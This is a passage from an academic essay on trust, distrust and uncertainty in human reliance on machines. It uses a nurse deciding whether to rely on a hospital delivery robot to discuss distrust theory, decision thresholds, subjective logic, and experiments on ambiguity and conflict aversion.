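The managers then put up a notice saying that the records are only for restocking. A nurse who trusted them would be reassured, but this nurse thinks they would put up the same notice even if it were false. Smithson thinks that distrust, like trust, adds doubts of its own, including doubt about whether what the distrusted party says is true. The nurse at first doubted only the managers' intentions, but now also doubts the notice, which could have settled the matter.

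If the nurse believes the managers are spying on the ward, she may also feel entitled to hide things from them, so she orders some of the morphine through another ward's account and enters false reasons for the rest. Smithson describes distrust as giving people a moral licence to create unknowns by withholding information or deceiving the other party. The managers now have inaccurate records. When they notice that the figures do not match, they order an audit, which the nurse takes as proof that she was right.

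Smithson suggests that people would find it easier to justify deceiving a machine than deceiving a person. This is plausible if they think only of the machine, which a lie cannot hurt. But the nurse's false entries also mislead the managers and perhaps the pharmacist, so she may need the same justification as for lying to them directly.

If the nurse is wrong about the managers, she is unlikely to find out, because she avoids the robot and so doesn't see that it can record her orders for months without anything bad happening. If she had wrongly trusted the robot instead, she would probably have learned of her mistake when a delivery failed.

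She may also read favourable evidence as unfavourable. Trudy Govier observes that people who distrust someone tend to view even that person's good behaviour as suspicious and misleading. If the managers invite the nurse to inspect the records, she may suspect that they have prepared a harmless version for her. Karen Jones, whose work D'Cruz discusses, adds that people may feel anxious about relying on someone even when they believe that person is trustworthy, so changing the nurse's beliefs might not be enough. Jones's example of biased distrust is how often police in the United States stop young black men, who appear to the police to be signalling that they are untrustworthy even when they are doing nothing.

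Distrusting a person can make them less trustworthy. Someone who finds that nothing they do will earn trust has less incentive to be trustworthy and fewer chances to practise it. A robot cannot become discouraged, but one that learned from past orders which drugs to carry could perform worse if nurses falsified the orders. The nurses would then have a real reason to distrust its performance, although their own false entries had caused the problem.

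Distrust also spreads from one matter to another more easily than trust does. D'Cruz says he may distrust someone with the wiring in his house but not with the plumbing. But if an electrician offers to do wiring beyond his skill, D'Cruz may conclude that the electrician does not know his own limits, and then doubt what he says about other jobs too. Distrust of someone's goodwill spreads even further. A nurse who thinks the managers are indifferent to her ward will probably distrust them about other things besides morphine.

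### Whether distrust settles doubt

So far distrust has only added to the nurse's uncertainty, but many theorists think it can also reduce uncertainty. Luhmann treated mistrust, like trust, as a way of coping with too many possible futures, and Lewicki and colleagues include confidence in their definition of distrust. A nurse who is certain that the robot will be late no longer wonders whether to wait for it and goes to the pharmacy herself every time.

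This certainty may be about character more than conduct. Hawley denies that distrust requires a confident prediction of misbehaviour, and D'Cruz illustrates this with a patient who distrusts a doctor, suspecting, for instance, general inattention or too much openness to favours from drug companies, without expecting any particular mistake. The patient has decided not to depend on this doctor, but is now unsure about other things, such as whether the last prescription was right and whom to ask about it.

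The two views are compatible if they describe uncertainty about different things. Distrust can settle what attitude to take and whether to rely on someone, but it increases doubt about what is true whenever the distrusted party is also the main source of information. The nurse who fetches every drug herself has little to wonder about, because she no longer needs the robot or anything its makers tell her, but one who must use the robot at night expects the worst and has to check every delivery.

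How uncertainty relates to distrust may also depend on the stage of distrust. Kirton's office worker doubts Sophie for weeks before becoming sure that she cannot be trusted. An experimenter who questioned the worker in the third week would find suspicion accompanied by uncertainty, but one who waited until the sixth might find that distrust had replaced the uncertainty.

### Evidence about machines

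Most of these theories concern people, so it is unclear how far they apply to machines. For *Understanding Trust in Automation*, Biermann, Otten and Ziefle (2023) interviewed 21 adults in German about what trust and distrust meant to them, then surveyed 90 people, most of them university graduates. The survey described a self-driving shuttle and a home-assistance system that uses video to recognize movements and detect falls.

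In the interviews, people described trust as being able to give up control, and distrust as having no control and being unable to rely on others. Some thought these ideas applied equally to technology. Others thought trust in technology involved less feeling and more knowledge of how well a device worked. A 73-year-old man said of technology he could not believe that "it's not about distrust, it's about having knowledge". He seems to have meant that he could know a device was unreliable without resenting it. Lee and See would describe such a user as well calibrated.

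Biermann and colleagues analysed the survey using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers vary together. They found two groups among the questions on trust and three among those on distrust, and concluded that trust and distrust are distinct but closely related. The analysis cannot establish this, because they analysed the two sets of questions separately, so questions from different sets could not fall into the same group. A proper test would analyse all the questions together. Even then, positively and negatively worded questions can separate because of how people respond to the wording, so researchers would also need to show that trust and distrust have different causes or effects.

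The questions were also about trust and distrust in general. People who agreed that distrust comes from experience and disappointment, and that it increases discomfort, reported more trust in the self-driving shuttle (correlation .47). Respondents were describing their idea of distrust, not how much of it they felt, so this does not mean that distrustful people trusted the shuttle. No group of questions was significantly related to trust in the home-assistance system.

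One result suggests that ordinary users have not settled the theoretical dispute either. People who agreed that distrust is the complete opposite of trust also tended to agree that the two can exist at the same time, so these statements fell into the same group.

Duenas-Cid and Calzati report better evidence that distrust of machines works differently from low trust. Lyons and colleagues (2011) found that trust and distrust affected people's confidence in decisions made with automated information technology in different ways and at different moments. The two-dimensional view predicts this kind of difference, but the finding concerns confidence in a decision, not whether people try to protect themselves from the machine.

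Smithson's suggestion that people lie more readily to machines remains a conjecture. He offered no measurements, and noted that researchers had rather neglected the consequences of distrust between people and robots. Biermann and colleagues asked whether people would trust and use the two technologies, but not what people would tell them. An experimenter could have two groups of patients report their alcohol use to the same medical program, tell only one group that an insurer will see the answers, and compare the answers with blood tests. Testing Smithson's comparison would also require two more groups who report their alcohol use to a human nurse.

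### Healthy distrust

The patients who lied to that program might have good reason to distrust it. Paaßen and colleagues call a justified, careful stance towards particular uses of AI "healthy distrust". They imagine a system that estimates people's risk of future illnesses, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. A customer could still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer would make more money by overestimating risks, even if it does not do so. The customer might also be unable to see how the system reaches a score, or believe that no machine should make such a decision.

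In this account, people distrust how the system is used as well as the system itself. They could welcome the same program in a clinic that used it to offer earlier screening. Paaßen and colleagues also use Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which comes from a person's own decision, and a danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by adopting the program, and this decision exposes its customers to a danger. It makes little sense to ask the customers for trust when they had no choice.

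Schul and colleagues reported in 2008 that distrustful people did better than trusting people in unusual environments, where routine strategies were less useful. But distrust also makes people more likely to reject correct information as well as false information. Mayo therefore recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, which is close to Ullmann-Margalit's position between trust and distrust. Mayo concedes that this helps only people who already know something about the subject, and people often ask an AI system for advice because they lack that knowledge.

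Critics can object that healthy distrust is just calibrated trust under a new name, since a well-calibrated person already places little trust in a system that deserves little. Paaßen and colleagues admit that their term overlaps substantially with existing ones but maintain that a gap remains. In the insurance case, the gap is smaller than they suggest. A system that accurately raises a customer's premium does not serve the customer's goals, so calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense would be low even though the system performs perfectly.

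Calibration omits the protective part of distrust. Two customers may trust the system equally little, but only one asks for the reasons behind her score, keeps copies of her medical records and complains to the regulator. Healthy distrust includes these actions, which a measure of how well her trust matches the system's performance would not capture. The belief that machines should never decide on insurance seems better described as a moral objection than as distrust, because a customer could hold it while knowing exactly what the system will do.

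Paaßen and colleagues also claim that people who oversee AI systems need some distrust, because they must anticipate failures. That stretches the meaning of distrust too far, since a nurse can trust the robot and still know that it sometimes gets stuck. Overseers need to stay uncertain enough to check the system, but they can do so without firmly expecting it to perform badly.

Anyone using a term for justified distrust also needs a way to identify unjustified distrust, particularly because Paaßen and colleagues include vague unease that people cannot yet explain. They propose judging distrust by what it relies on. If a doctor doubts an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with years of experience, colleagues can examine whether that experience is relevant. By the same test, the nurse's suspicion about the morphine records is only as reliable as her source, and she could begin by asking whoever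 told her about the records how they knew.

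## How uncertainty enters the decision to rely

A nurse who is unsure about the delivery robot still has to decide whether to wait for it or walk to the pharmacy. Decision theory compares her estimate of the robot's probability of success with the lowest probability at which relying on it is worthwhile. Her estimate depends on the robot's record and on what she assumed before it had one, while the minimum depends on what she could gain and lose.

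### The threshold for relying

Suppose the nurse is certain that she could fetch the antibiotic in time herself, and give that outcome a value of zero. If she relies on the robot and it succeeds, she is better off by G, the value of the walk she saves. If it fails, she is worse off by L, the harm from the late dose. If the robot succeeds with probability p, relying on it is worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L.

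She should rely on the robot if this is more than zero, which means that pG must exceed L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so the condition is

p > L / (G + L).

If the late dose is six times as bad as the saved walk is good, G is 1, L is 6 and the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the robot is carrying pillowcases, and a late delivery is only as bad as the saved walk is good, the threshold is 0.5. In James Coleman's equivalent formula, trusting is worth the risk if the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are greater than L/G. For the antibiotic, those odds must be better than six to one.

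In 1958 the psychologist Morton Deutsch limited trust to cases where the potential damage exceeds the advantage, as Luhmann later did. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that this condition excludes many ordinary cases of trust without any benefit to the theory. The formula works without it, since the threshold falls below 0.5 when the loss is smaller than the gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone also point out that trust comes in degrees, but the decision to rely is yes or no. A nurse who puts the robot's chances at 0.85 trusts it almost as much as one who puts them at 0.87, but only the second should wait for it.

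The formula applies only if the alternative is safe. A nurse who doubts she could reach the pharmacy in time has less to lose by sending the robot, so her threshold is lower.

### The threshold as a standard of proof

Courts also have to act on uncertain evidence. Smithson defines a standard of proof as the strength and weight of evidence that people require to regard a case as proven. Western courts usually decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities but convict defendants only if their guilt is beyond reasonable doubt. The threshold suggests why these standards differ. If wrongly favouring one side in a civil dispute is as bad as wrongly favouring the other, L equals G and the court needs a probability above 0.5. A criminal court that considers a false conviction nineteen times as bad as a false acquittal needs a probability above 0.95.

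People can therefore agree about the evidence but disagree about whether it is sufficient. A manufacturer might regard a late delivery as only twice as bad as a punctual one is good, which gives a threshold of 0.67. If both sides estimate the robot's chance of delivering on time at 0.83, the manufacturer will consider it proven, but the nurse, whose threshold is 0.86, will not. Further tests won't settle the dispute if their results stay between the two thresholds. Smithson expected problems when designers and users have different standards, and thought that agreeing on a standard should be part of developing and testing autonomous machines.

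The computer scientist Stephen Marsh designed another threshold for programs that must decide whether to cooperate. In *And so, to Calculations* (Marsh, 2021), the threshold is the perceived risk divided by the other party's perceived competence, multiplied by the importance of the situation. The program cooperates if its trust in the other party for that situation is above this threshold. Marsh calculates that trust by multiplying the situation's utility, its importance and a general estimate of the other party's trustworthiness. But importance multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so it doesn't affect the decision. Marsh invites readers to adapt the formulas, and a user who wanted importance to matter would have to do so. In the simpler threshold, the importance of the dose affects the decision through L, which the nurse can discuss with a doctor.

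### Estimating the probability from a record

If the robot made nine of its first ten deliveries on time, the obvious estimate of p is 0.9. A robot with 900 on-time deliveries out of 1,000 would get the same estimate, although the nurse knows much more about it. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic, which represents this difference.

Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, argues that a single probability cannot express "I don't know". Someone might give 0.5 both as the chance that a fair coin lands heads, where they know the odds exactly, and as the chance of life on a planet in a particular solar system, where they have hardly any basis for the figure. People who must supply a probability without evidence will make one up and draw unreliable conclusions from it.

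An opinion in subjective logic therefore contains three numbers, called belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, explain how to calculate them from a record of r successes and s failures. They include a constant, the prior weight, which determines how quickly evidence replaces uncertainty. With a prior weight of 2, the formulas are

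belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 works like two extra deliveries whose results nobody knows. They make up a smaller share of the total as the robot makes more real deliveries. To get one probability to compare with the threshold, the nurse also needs a base rate, which is the probability of success she would assume without any record. She then calculates

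expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty.

With a base rate of 0.5, she in effect counts one of the two extra deliveries as a success and one as a failure. The table shows the formulas' results for several records and base rates, using the antibiotic's threshold of 0.86.

| Punctual deliveries | Base rate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability | Above 0.86? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
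| 9 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.83 | No |
| 900 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 9 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.90 | Yes |
| No record | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| 5 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.50 | No |
| No record | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |

With a base rate of 0.5, the nurse should send the robot with 900 successes in 1,000 for the antibiotic, but not yet the one with nine in ten. A mediocre robot could easily get lucky over ten deliveries, but not over 1,000. For the robot with the shorter record, 18 successes in 20 would be just enough, giving 0.864.

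Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each long-run success rate is. With no record and a base rate of 0.5, the curve is flat because every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Evidence makes the curve narrower. Its standard deviation, a measure of its width, is about 0.10 after nine successes in ten attempts and about 0.01 after 900 in 1,000.

These calculations treat all deliveries alike. Suppose the robot made 760 of 800 daytime deliveries on time but only 140 of 200 at night. Its total is still 900 in 1,000, but its expected probability is 0.95 by day and 0.70 at night, which is well below the threshold. The nurse could count night deliveries separately, but she would then have a shorter record, and splitting it further by ward or day of the week would soon leave very few deliveries in each group.

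### Presumptive trust and the burden of proof

A base rate of 0.5 means the nurse has no more reason to expect success than failure, but she often has other evidence. If nine in ten deliveries by certified robots of this type arrive on time, she can use a base rate of 0.9. The robot with nine successes in ten then has an expected probability of 0.90 and passes, although it failed before on the same record. Any base rate above about 0.64 would have been enough. After 1,000 deliveries the choice of base rate hardly matters, since even changing it from 0 to 1 would raise the expected probability by only 0.002.

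Kramer and Lewicki use "presumptive trust" for trust that people have by default, often without noticing, before they have direct evidence about the trustee. It comes from reputation and from belonging to a group or organization, and they trace it to shared identities, roles and rules. Smithson applied the idea to machines. People extend role-based trust to a robot when they trust the field of robotics and the training of its engineers, or trust a manufacturer to hire good ones. Rule-based trust would come from expecting the robot to follow its programmed procedures and expecting those procedures to suit the people around it. Smithson thought shared identity was unlikely to make people trust machines.

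Marsh's model starts from "basic trust", a general willingness to trust that people acquire from all their earlier experiences, and applies it to a stranger when there is no other information. Basic trust describes the trustor, whereas the base rate in the example describes certified robots. A nurse who has often seen hospital equipment fail might start with a trust of 0.4 even though nine in ten deliveries by certified robots arrive on time.

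The base rate also helps determine who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must make the case against the default position. The burden is on the robot if the base rate is below the threshold, and on anyone who doubts the robot if it is above. With a base rate of 0.5, the nurse should fetch the antibiotic herself until the robot has made six successful deliveries in a row, which brings it to 0.875. The certified robot starts at 0.90, so she should send it for the antibiotic on its first day. For a drug with a threshold of 0.95, the burden would be on the robot again. In 2018 Smithson thought that the burden would usually fall on the machine, but that people might increasingly presume machines trustworthy as they became more advanced and more like humans.

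The nurse may be reluctant to entrust an antibiotic to a robot that has never made a delivery. Smithson's definition of a standard of proof includes the weight of evidence, and this robot's record has none. She could add a rule that uncertainty must be no higher than 0.1, which would require at least eighteen deliveries. But if she believes the robot has a 0.90 chance of success tonight, the rule makes her give up a choice that is better on average. Her reluctance makes more sense if she doubts the base rate. The certified robots may have worked in newer hospitals with faster lifts, so their success rate may not apply to hers.

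The prior weight of 2 also makes presumptive trust easy to lose. If the certified robot fails on its first delivery, its expected probability drops from 0.90 to 0.60, and it needs six successes to pass again. This penalty is too severe if the certificate is based on thousands of tests in similar hospitals. The nurse could give the prior more weight or add the test results to the record, but she would first have to judge how closely the test conditions matched those on her ward.

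### No record and a mixed record

If the base rate is 0.5, a new robot and one with five punctual deliveries in ten both have an expected probability of 0.50. The nurse has no evidence about the new robot but good evidence that the other is often late. Jøsang and colleagues call a lack of evidence vacuity, and evidence that supports incompatible conclusions dissonance. Her opinion of the new robot has high vacuity, and her opinion of the other has high dissonance. The uncertainty figure in the formulas measures only vacuity. It is 0.17 after any ten deliveries, whether five or all ten were punctual, so the nurse must compare belief with disbelief to see whether the evidence is mixed.

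Theories that define trust as a single probability cannot easily represent this difference, as the case of Kirton's office worker showed. Marsh's model, which measures trust from −1 to just below +1, has a similar problem at zero. He accepts that zero can mean a lack of information, ambivalence or a decision not yet made, depending on the context.

Neither robot should carry the antibiotic tonight, but their next deliveries should change the nurse's judgement of them by different amounts. The new robot passes the threshold for the antibiotic after six successes in a row. The robot with the mixed record needs 31, because its five failures still count against it. Trying out the new robot is therefore more useful. If a late delivery of dressings is only half as bad as an on-time one is good, the threshold for dressings is 0.33, and the nurse can send the new robot for those while it builds a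 record. She should count these successes towards the antibiotic only if the two jobs are similar enough.

### Whether people use the probability

The threshold shows what a nurse should do given her estimate and her aims, but people may not decide this way. In *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, Evans and Krueger (2017) tested how strongly the probability of success affects decisions to trust. Participants could take a safe payment or trust another player, who would then either share a larger sum or keep most of it. Evans and Krueger varied the "cost-benefit ratio" of the payments, which equals L/(G + L). They had found in earlier experiments that people responded more to changes in the payments than to changes in probability, even when both had the same effect on the average return.

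In the first experiment, 244 online participants each made 24 decisions. One group estimated the other players' behaviour only after making all its decisions, another did so just before each decision, and a third was told how many players out of 100 had shared. All three groups trusted at about the same rate, between 54 and 55 per cent. But each one-percentage-point increase in the probability of sharing was associated with an increase in the odds of trusting of 0.8 per cent in the first group, 6.3 per cent in the second and 13.5 per cent in the third.

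People who gave their estimates afterwards may have forgotten what they expected when they decided, which would make the link look weaker than it was. Those who gave an estimate just before deciding may have wanted to appear consistent. Neither problem affects the group that received the figures, and its results show that people can use a probability when they are given one.

In the second experiment, some of the 200 participants received an exact probability, such as 60 per cent, and others received a range, such as 50 to 70 per cent. People given ranges were less responsive to the probability. An extra percentage point raised their odds of taking the risk by only 4 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for people given exact figures. The ranges did not significantly change how often people took the risk overall.

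Half the participants in the second experiment faced a random number generator instead of a person, with equivalent probabilities and payments. These participants took the risk less often (44 per cent against 52 per cent) and responded less to the probabilities. Some other experimenters have instead found people more reluctant to take the risk with a person, perhaps because people dislike being betrayed. A delivery robot is neither a person nor a random number generator, so the experiment does not show which result would apply to it.

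### Attitudes to unknown odds in a trust game

The economists Li, Turmunkh and Wakker studied how people's decisions to trust a partner depend on their beliefs about that partner and their attitudes to unknown probabilities. They recruited 182 participants at the Erasmus School of Economics and paired each with an anonymous partner. As trustors, participants could choose a sure €10 for each of the two, or let the partner choose among three ways of dividing a larger sum.

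| Partner's choice | Trustor receives | Partner receives | Share of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | €15 | €15 | 22% |
| Middle | €10 | €18 | 25% |
| Selfish | €8 | €22 | 53% |

After deciding whether to trust, participants chose between bets. One bet paid €15 if the partner had chosen a particular division, such as reciprocating, and the other paid €15 with a stated probability. The experimenters adjusted this probability to estimate the matching probability, at which the participant would find the two bets equally attractive. They did this for each of the three divisions and for each pair, such as "reciprocate or middle". Participants then made the partner's decision themselves. Everybody knew that one decision, already sealed in an envelope, would determine their payment, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

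A low matching probability for reciprocating could mean that someone expects a selfish partner or that they dislike betting on unknown odds. The experimenters separated the two by averaging. One of the three divisions must happen, so a person's probabilities for them add up to one and average 1/3, whatever the person believes about the partner. Each division belongs to two of the three pairs, so the probabilities for pairs average 2/3. Anyone who treats bets on the partner like bets with known odds will have matching probabilities with these averages. The experimenters measured departures from them with two indices, where "single" and "pair" stand for a participant's average matching probabilities:

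ambiguity aversion = 1 − pair − single

insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (pair − single).

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds, and insensitivity is a failure to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. A person who marks every bet on the partner down by ten percentage points has averages of 0.23 and 0.57, and scores 0.2 for aversion and 0 for insensitivity. Someone who treats every bet as fifty-fifty scores 0 for aversion and 1 for insensitivity. Earlier researchers, following Daniel Ellsberg, had usually measured attitudes to ambiguity with urns of coloured balls, but people may feel differently about an urn than about whether a partner is trustworthy.

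The experimenters excluded 20 participants whose answers were repeatedly inconsistent. Of the others, 54 per cent trusted their partner. The median participant was neither averse to ambiguity nor attracted to it, but was somewhat insensitive. In the regressions, people who were one standard deviation more averse to ambiguity were 8 percentage points less likely to trust. The same increase in optimism about the partner went with a rise of 26 points for people with no insensitivity, 22 points for those with the median score and 15 points for those at the 75th percentile. Insensitivity therefore made people act less on their beliefs, discouraging optimists from trusting but encouraging pessimists. Evans and Krueger's participants likewise responded less to the probabilities when these were vague.

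These are correlations, and participants placed their bets after deciding whether to trust, so some may have bet cautiously to be consistent with a refusal. The effects also come from interactions between people, so their size may differ when people deal with machines.

Given how the partners behaved, trusting paid €10.04 on average (0.22 × 15 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.53 × 8), against a sure €10 for not trusting. The middle division also leaves the trustor with €10, while reciprocation gains the trustor €5 and the remaining division loses €2. Trusting therefore pays on average if partners reciprocate in more than 2/7 (0.286) of the cases where they don't choose the middle division. The actual share was 0.293. Li and colleagues write that trusting participants lost money on average, which does not fit these shares unless the people who trusted happened to have worse partners.

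The median participant thought all three divisions equally likely, which makes trusting worth €11 on average. Yet 46 per cent of trustors refused. Li and colleagues illustrate how ambiguity aversion could lead someone with this belief to refuse. If a trustor gives half the weight to the worst outcome and half to the €11 average, trusting is worth only €9.50. A trustor who dislikes ending up poorer than the partner might also refuse, so an observer could not tell from the refusal alone which motive caused it.

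Participants also answered standard survey questions, such as whether most people can be trusted. Their answers rose with their optimism about the partner but were unrelated to either index. A nurse could therefore strongly agree with the statement "I trust the robot" and still walk to the pharmacy herself because nobody has told her the robot's failure rate. She would be describing her expectations accurately, but a researcher would also need to know her attitude to unknown odds to predict her behavior.

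### Whether a probability leaves out trust itself

The threshold uses only one fact about the nurse's trust, her estimate of p. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a probability because they see it as a structure of beliefs and goals. They are answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that researchers could drop the word "trust" from the study of commerce because calculations of risk already cover it. They agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability.

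In one of their examples, an anxious father learns that his daughter is out with a boy from his son's school. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than the probability that the boy will assault her, because he needs something to base an expectation on. A theory that contained only the probability could not explain why learning about the boy's honesty should change that probability while learning about his artistic talent should not.

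Castelfranchi and Falcone also separate trust in the trustee from trust in the circumstances. Suppose one hospital's robot works properly on 98 per cent of deliveries, but the lifts it needs are available for only 90 per cent. At another hospital, the robot works properly on 90 per cent and the lifts are available for 98 per cent. Deliveries at both have a 0.88 chance of success, but the first hospital should repair its lifts and the second its robot. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a person might rely on one robot and not the other, even though the probabilities are equal.

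A defender of the threshold can accept most of this. The nurse's beliefs about lifts and motors explain where her estimate comes from and what should change it, but only their combined effect on p matters when she decides whether to send the robot tonight. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves grant that trust implies a subjective probability. They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's opportunity, ability and willingness to act. This requires the beliefs to be independent, which they may not be if the same power cut can stop both the lift and the robot.

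The claim that people might decide differently at equal probabilities is harder to answer. A defender could say that the nurse would blame herself more for relying on a bad robot than for being unlucky with a lift, so L is larger for the bad robot. This is plausible, but a defender who adjusts L after every surprising choice can explain any behaviour. The defender therefore needs to measure L independently of the choice it is supposed to explain. Castelfranchi and Falcone offer examples of such choices but no experiment showing that people make them.

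Their model also lets a person set a limit on acceptable damage and refuse to rely on anything that could exceed it, however unlikely the damage or large the gain. No finite value of L can reproduce this. If L is 10,000 times G, the threshold is 0.9999, and a robot with a long enough record could still pass it. A nurse with such a limit for drugs whose delay could kill a patient will carry them herself, even after the robot has made a million punctual deliveries.

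## Chance, vagueness and disagreement as separate kinds of uncertainty

A nurse might use known odds (risk), a vague range (ambiguity) or two contradictory figures (conflict) to estimate that a robot has a 50 per cent chance of delivering on time. Experimenters have usually found that people treat such cases differently even when the estimate is the same, so her willingness to rely on the robot may depend on which kind of uncertainty she faces. They have also usually found that people do not respond to odds in proportion to their size, even when the odds are exact.

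### Known odds and the special place of zero

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, particularly when a lot is at stake. They also have trouble telling small probabilities apart, and often decide as if one in ten thousand were much the same as one in a million, though it is a hundred times as large. But they distinguish sharply between a tiny probability and zero.

Smithson inferred that a manufacturer would gain hardly any trust by cutting a machine's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, but a good deal by cutting it from 1 in 100,000 to zero. If he is right, the first improvement would earn less trust even though it helps patients more, preventing nine failures per 100,000 deliveries compared with one for the second.

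Overweighting small probabilities would not produce this result on its own unless it were extreme. Overweighting can be represented simply by raising each probability to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of 0.01, 1 in 100,000 gets about 0.003, and zero stays at zero. Reducing the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 then lowers the weight by 0.007, while reducing it from 1 in 100,000 to zero lowers the weight by only 0.003. The second reduction has the larger effect if the power is below about 0.3, but at that power a person would treat 1 in 10,000 like 1 in 16. Smithson's inference therefore depends mainly on people treating zero as different in kind from a small probability, perhaps because a nurse who thinks failure is impossible can stop planning for it.

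Nobody seems to have tested the inference on machines. Studies of AI advice tend to use systems that fail far more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, gave used-car buyers AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants who tried a robot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably never see it fail, so an experimenter would have to state the rate and hope they believed it.

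A claim that a system never fails is especially hard to believe. Even 300,000 deliveries without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Participants might trust a manufacturer more if it admits to a tiny failure rate than if it claims perfection.

### How a list of outcomes changes the estimate

People's estimates also depend on how many outcomes they have in mind. Someone who thinks of K possible outcomes tends to start by giving each a probability of 1/K, then adjusts for what they know. They usually adjust too little, so their final estimates stay too close to 1/K. Psychologists call this partition dependence because the estimates depend on how the person divides the possibilities. Smithson and Segale found it even when people gave their probabilities as ranges.

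A nurse who thinks of a delivery as either on time or not on time initially estimates the chance of failure at 50 per cent. If the manufacturer's brochure lists three ways the robot can arrive on time and groups all failures together, her initial estimate is 25 per cent. If a safety manual lists four ways to fail and one way to succeed, her initial estimate is 80 per cent.

The table shows how much this could matter for a robot that has made nine of its first ten deliveries on time. It uses each starting point as the base rate in the formula for combining a base rate with a delivery record.

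| Outcomes on the list | Starting chance of failure | Chance of failure after the ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| On time; not on time | 50% | 17% |
| On time by the east lift; on time by the west lift; on time by the ramp; not on time | 25% | 12.5% |
| On time; late; wrong ward; wrong drug; never arrives | 80% | 22% |

The nurse accepts a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent for the antibiotic, so she would send the robot after reading the brochure but not after reading the manual. Real people may adjust more or less than the formula does, and Smithson suggested the effect on trust in machines but did not measure it. If it occurs, it penalizes the manufacturer that describes its robot's faults most fully, at least until the robot has a long record.

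### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a paper on choices between known and unknown odds. In one of his examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, picks an urn and wins a prize if a ball drawn from it is that colour. Most people prefer the first urn, whether they bet on red or black.

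No single set of probabilities can justify preferring the first urn for both red and black. A player who prefers it for red must think the chance of drawing red from the second urn is below one half. If they also prefer it for black, they must think the chance of drawing black from the second urn is below one half too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one. The player seems to dislike the vagueness itself, or to expect unknown odds to turn out badly whatever they choose.

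Ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. The median player in the trust game described earlier did not show it. People may even seek ambiguity when their chances are poor. Suppose a patient in a distant annex needs a drug within minutes. One robot is known to get there in time on 5 per cent of attempts, and a new one has a chance of between 0 and 10 per cent. A nurse might well choose the new robot, because it could be twice as good and she has little to lose if it is worse.

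People do not always read a vague range pessimistically. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reanalysed data from 24 countries on how people understand phrases such as "very likely" in reports on climate change. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. In 75 per cent of cases, the best estimate was within five percentage points of the middle of the range. But participants were only interpreting a sentence, and had nothing to gain or lose from their answers.

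### Vague agreement and exact disagreement

To compare ambiguity with conflict, researchers need cases that offer the same range of possibilities. Suppose two sensors estimate the chance that a robot's battery will last until it reaches the ward. In the ambiguous case, both sensors give the same vague estimate, 20 to 80 per cent. In the conflicting case, they give exact estimates that differ, one of 20 per cent and the other of 80. The lowest figure, the highest figure and the midpoint are the same in both cases.

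*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies of this kind of choice. People generally preferred vague sources that agreed over exact sources that disagreed, and found the disagreeing sources less credible. Smithson suggested that this is because disagreement makes people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy, and because it forces people to disagree with at least one source. The nurse can accept even an uninformative range if both sensors support it, but she cannot accept both 20 and 80 per cent.

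The preference depended on how Smithson framed the outcome. People clearly avoided conflict when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. They preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely. A 20 to 80 per cent chance that the battery will last is also a 20 to 80 per cent chance that it will run out, so a designer might weaken the nurse's dislike of disagreement by displaying the chance of failure instead. Framing did not change how credible people found the sources, so they sometimes preferred to deal with sources they believed less.

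In *Conflict and Ambiguity* (Smithson, 2013), 395 adults compared experts' forecasts of global temperature or of the Australian dollar. For temperature, one pair of experts both predicted a rise of 2 to 6 degrees, while in the other pair one expert predicted 2 degrees and the other 6. The second pair conflicted more, according to 84 per cent of participants, but only 60 per cent said it made them more uncertain. A large minority were therefore at least as uncertain when experts agreed on a vague forecast as when they disagreed on precise ones.

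People also saw conflict between compatible forecasts. If one expert says 1 to 7 and another says 3 to 5, both can be right, and the midpoints are the same. But when participants compared nested ranges like these with a pair of identical ranges, 84 per cent in one comparison and 88 per cent in another thought the nested pair conflicted more. Smithson suggested that some people treat a difference in vagueness as a disagreement. The nurse might therefore think two sensors contradict each other when they differ only in precision.

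### Unclear and disputed records

Each ball drawn from Ellsberg's second urn is plainly red or black, so a player who draws enough of them learns the odds. But many real records contain outcomes that stay unclear. Suppose the robot has made 100 deliveries, of which 45 were on time and 15 were late, but a faulty clock left the other 40 without an arrival time. The on-time rate is between 45 and 85 per cent. The nurse could take the midpoint, 65 per cent. She could ignore the 40 unclear cases and calculate 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent, which is reasonable if the clock failed at random. Or she could assume all 40 were late and use 45 per cent.

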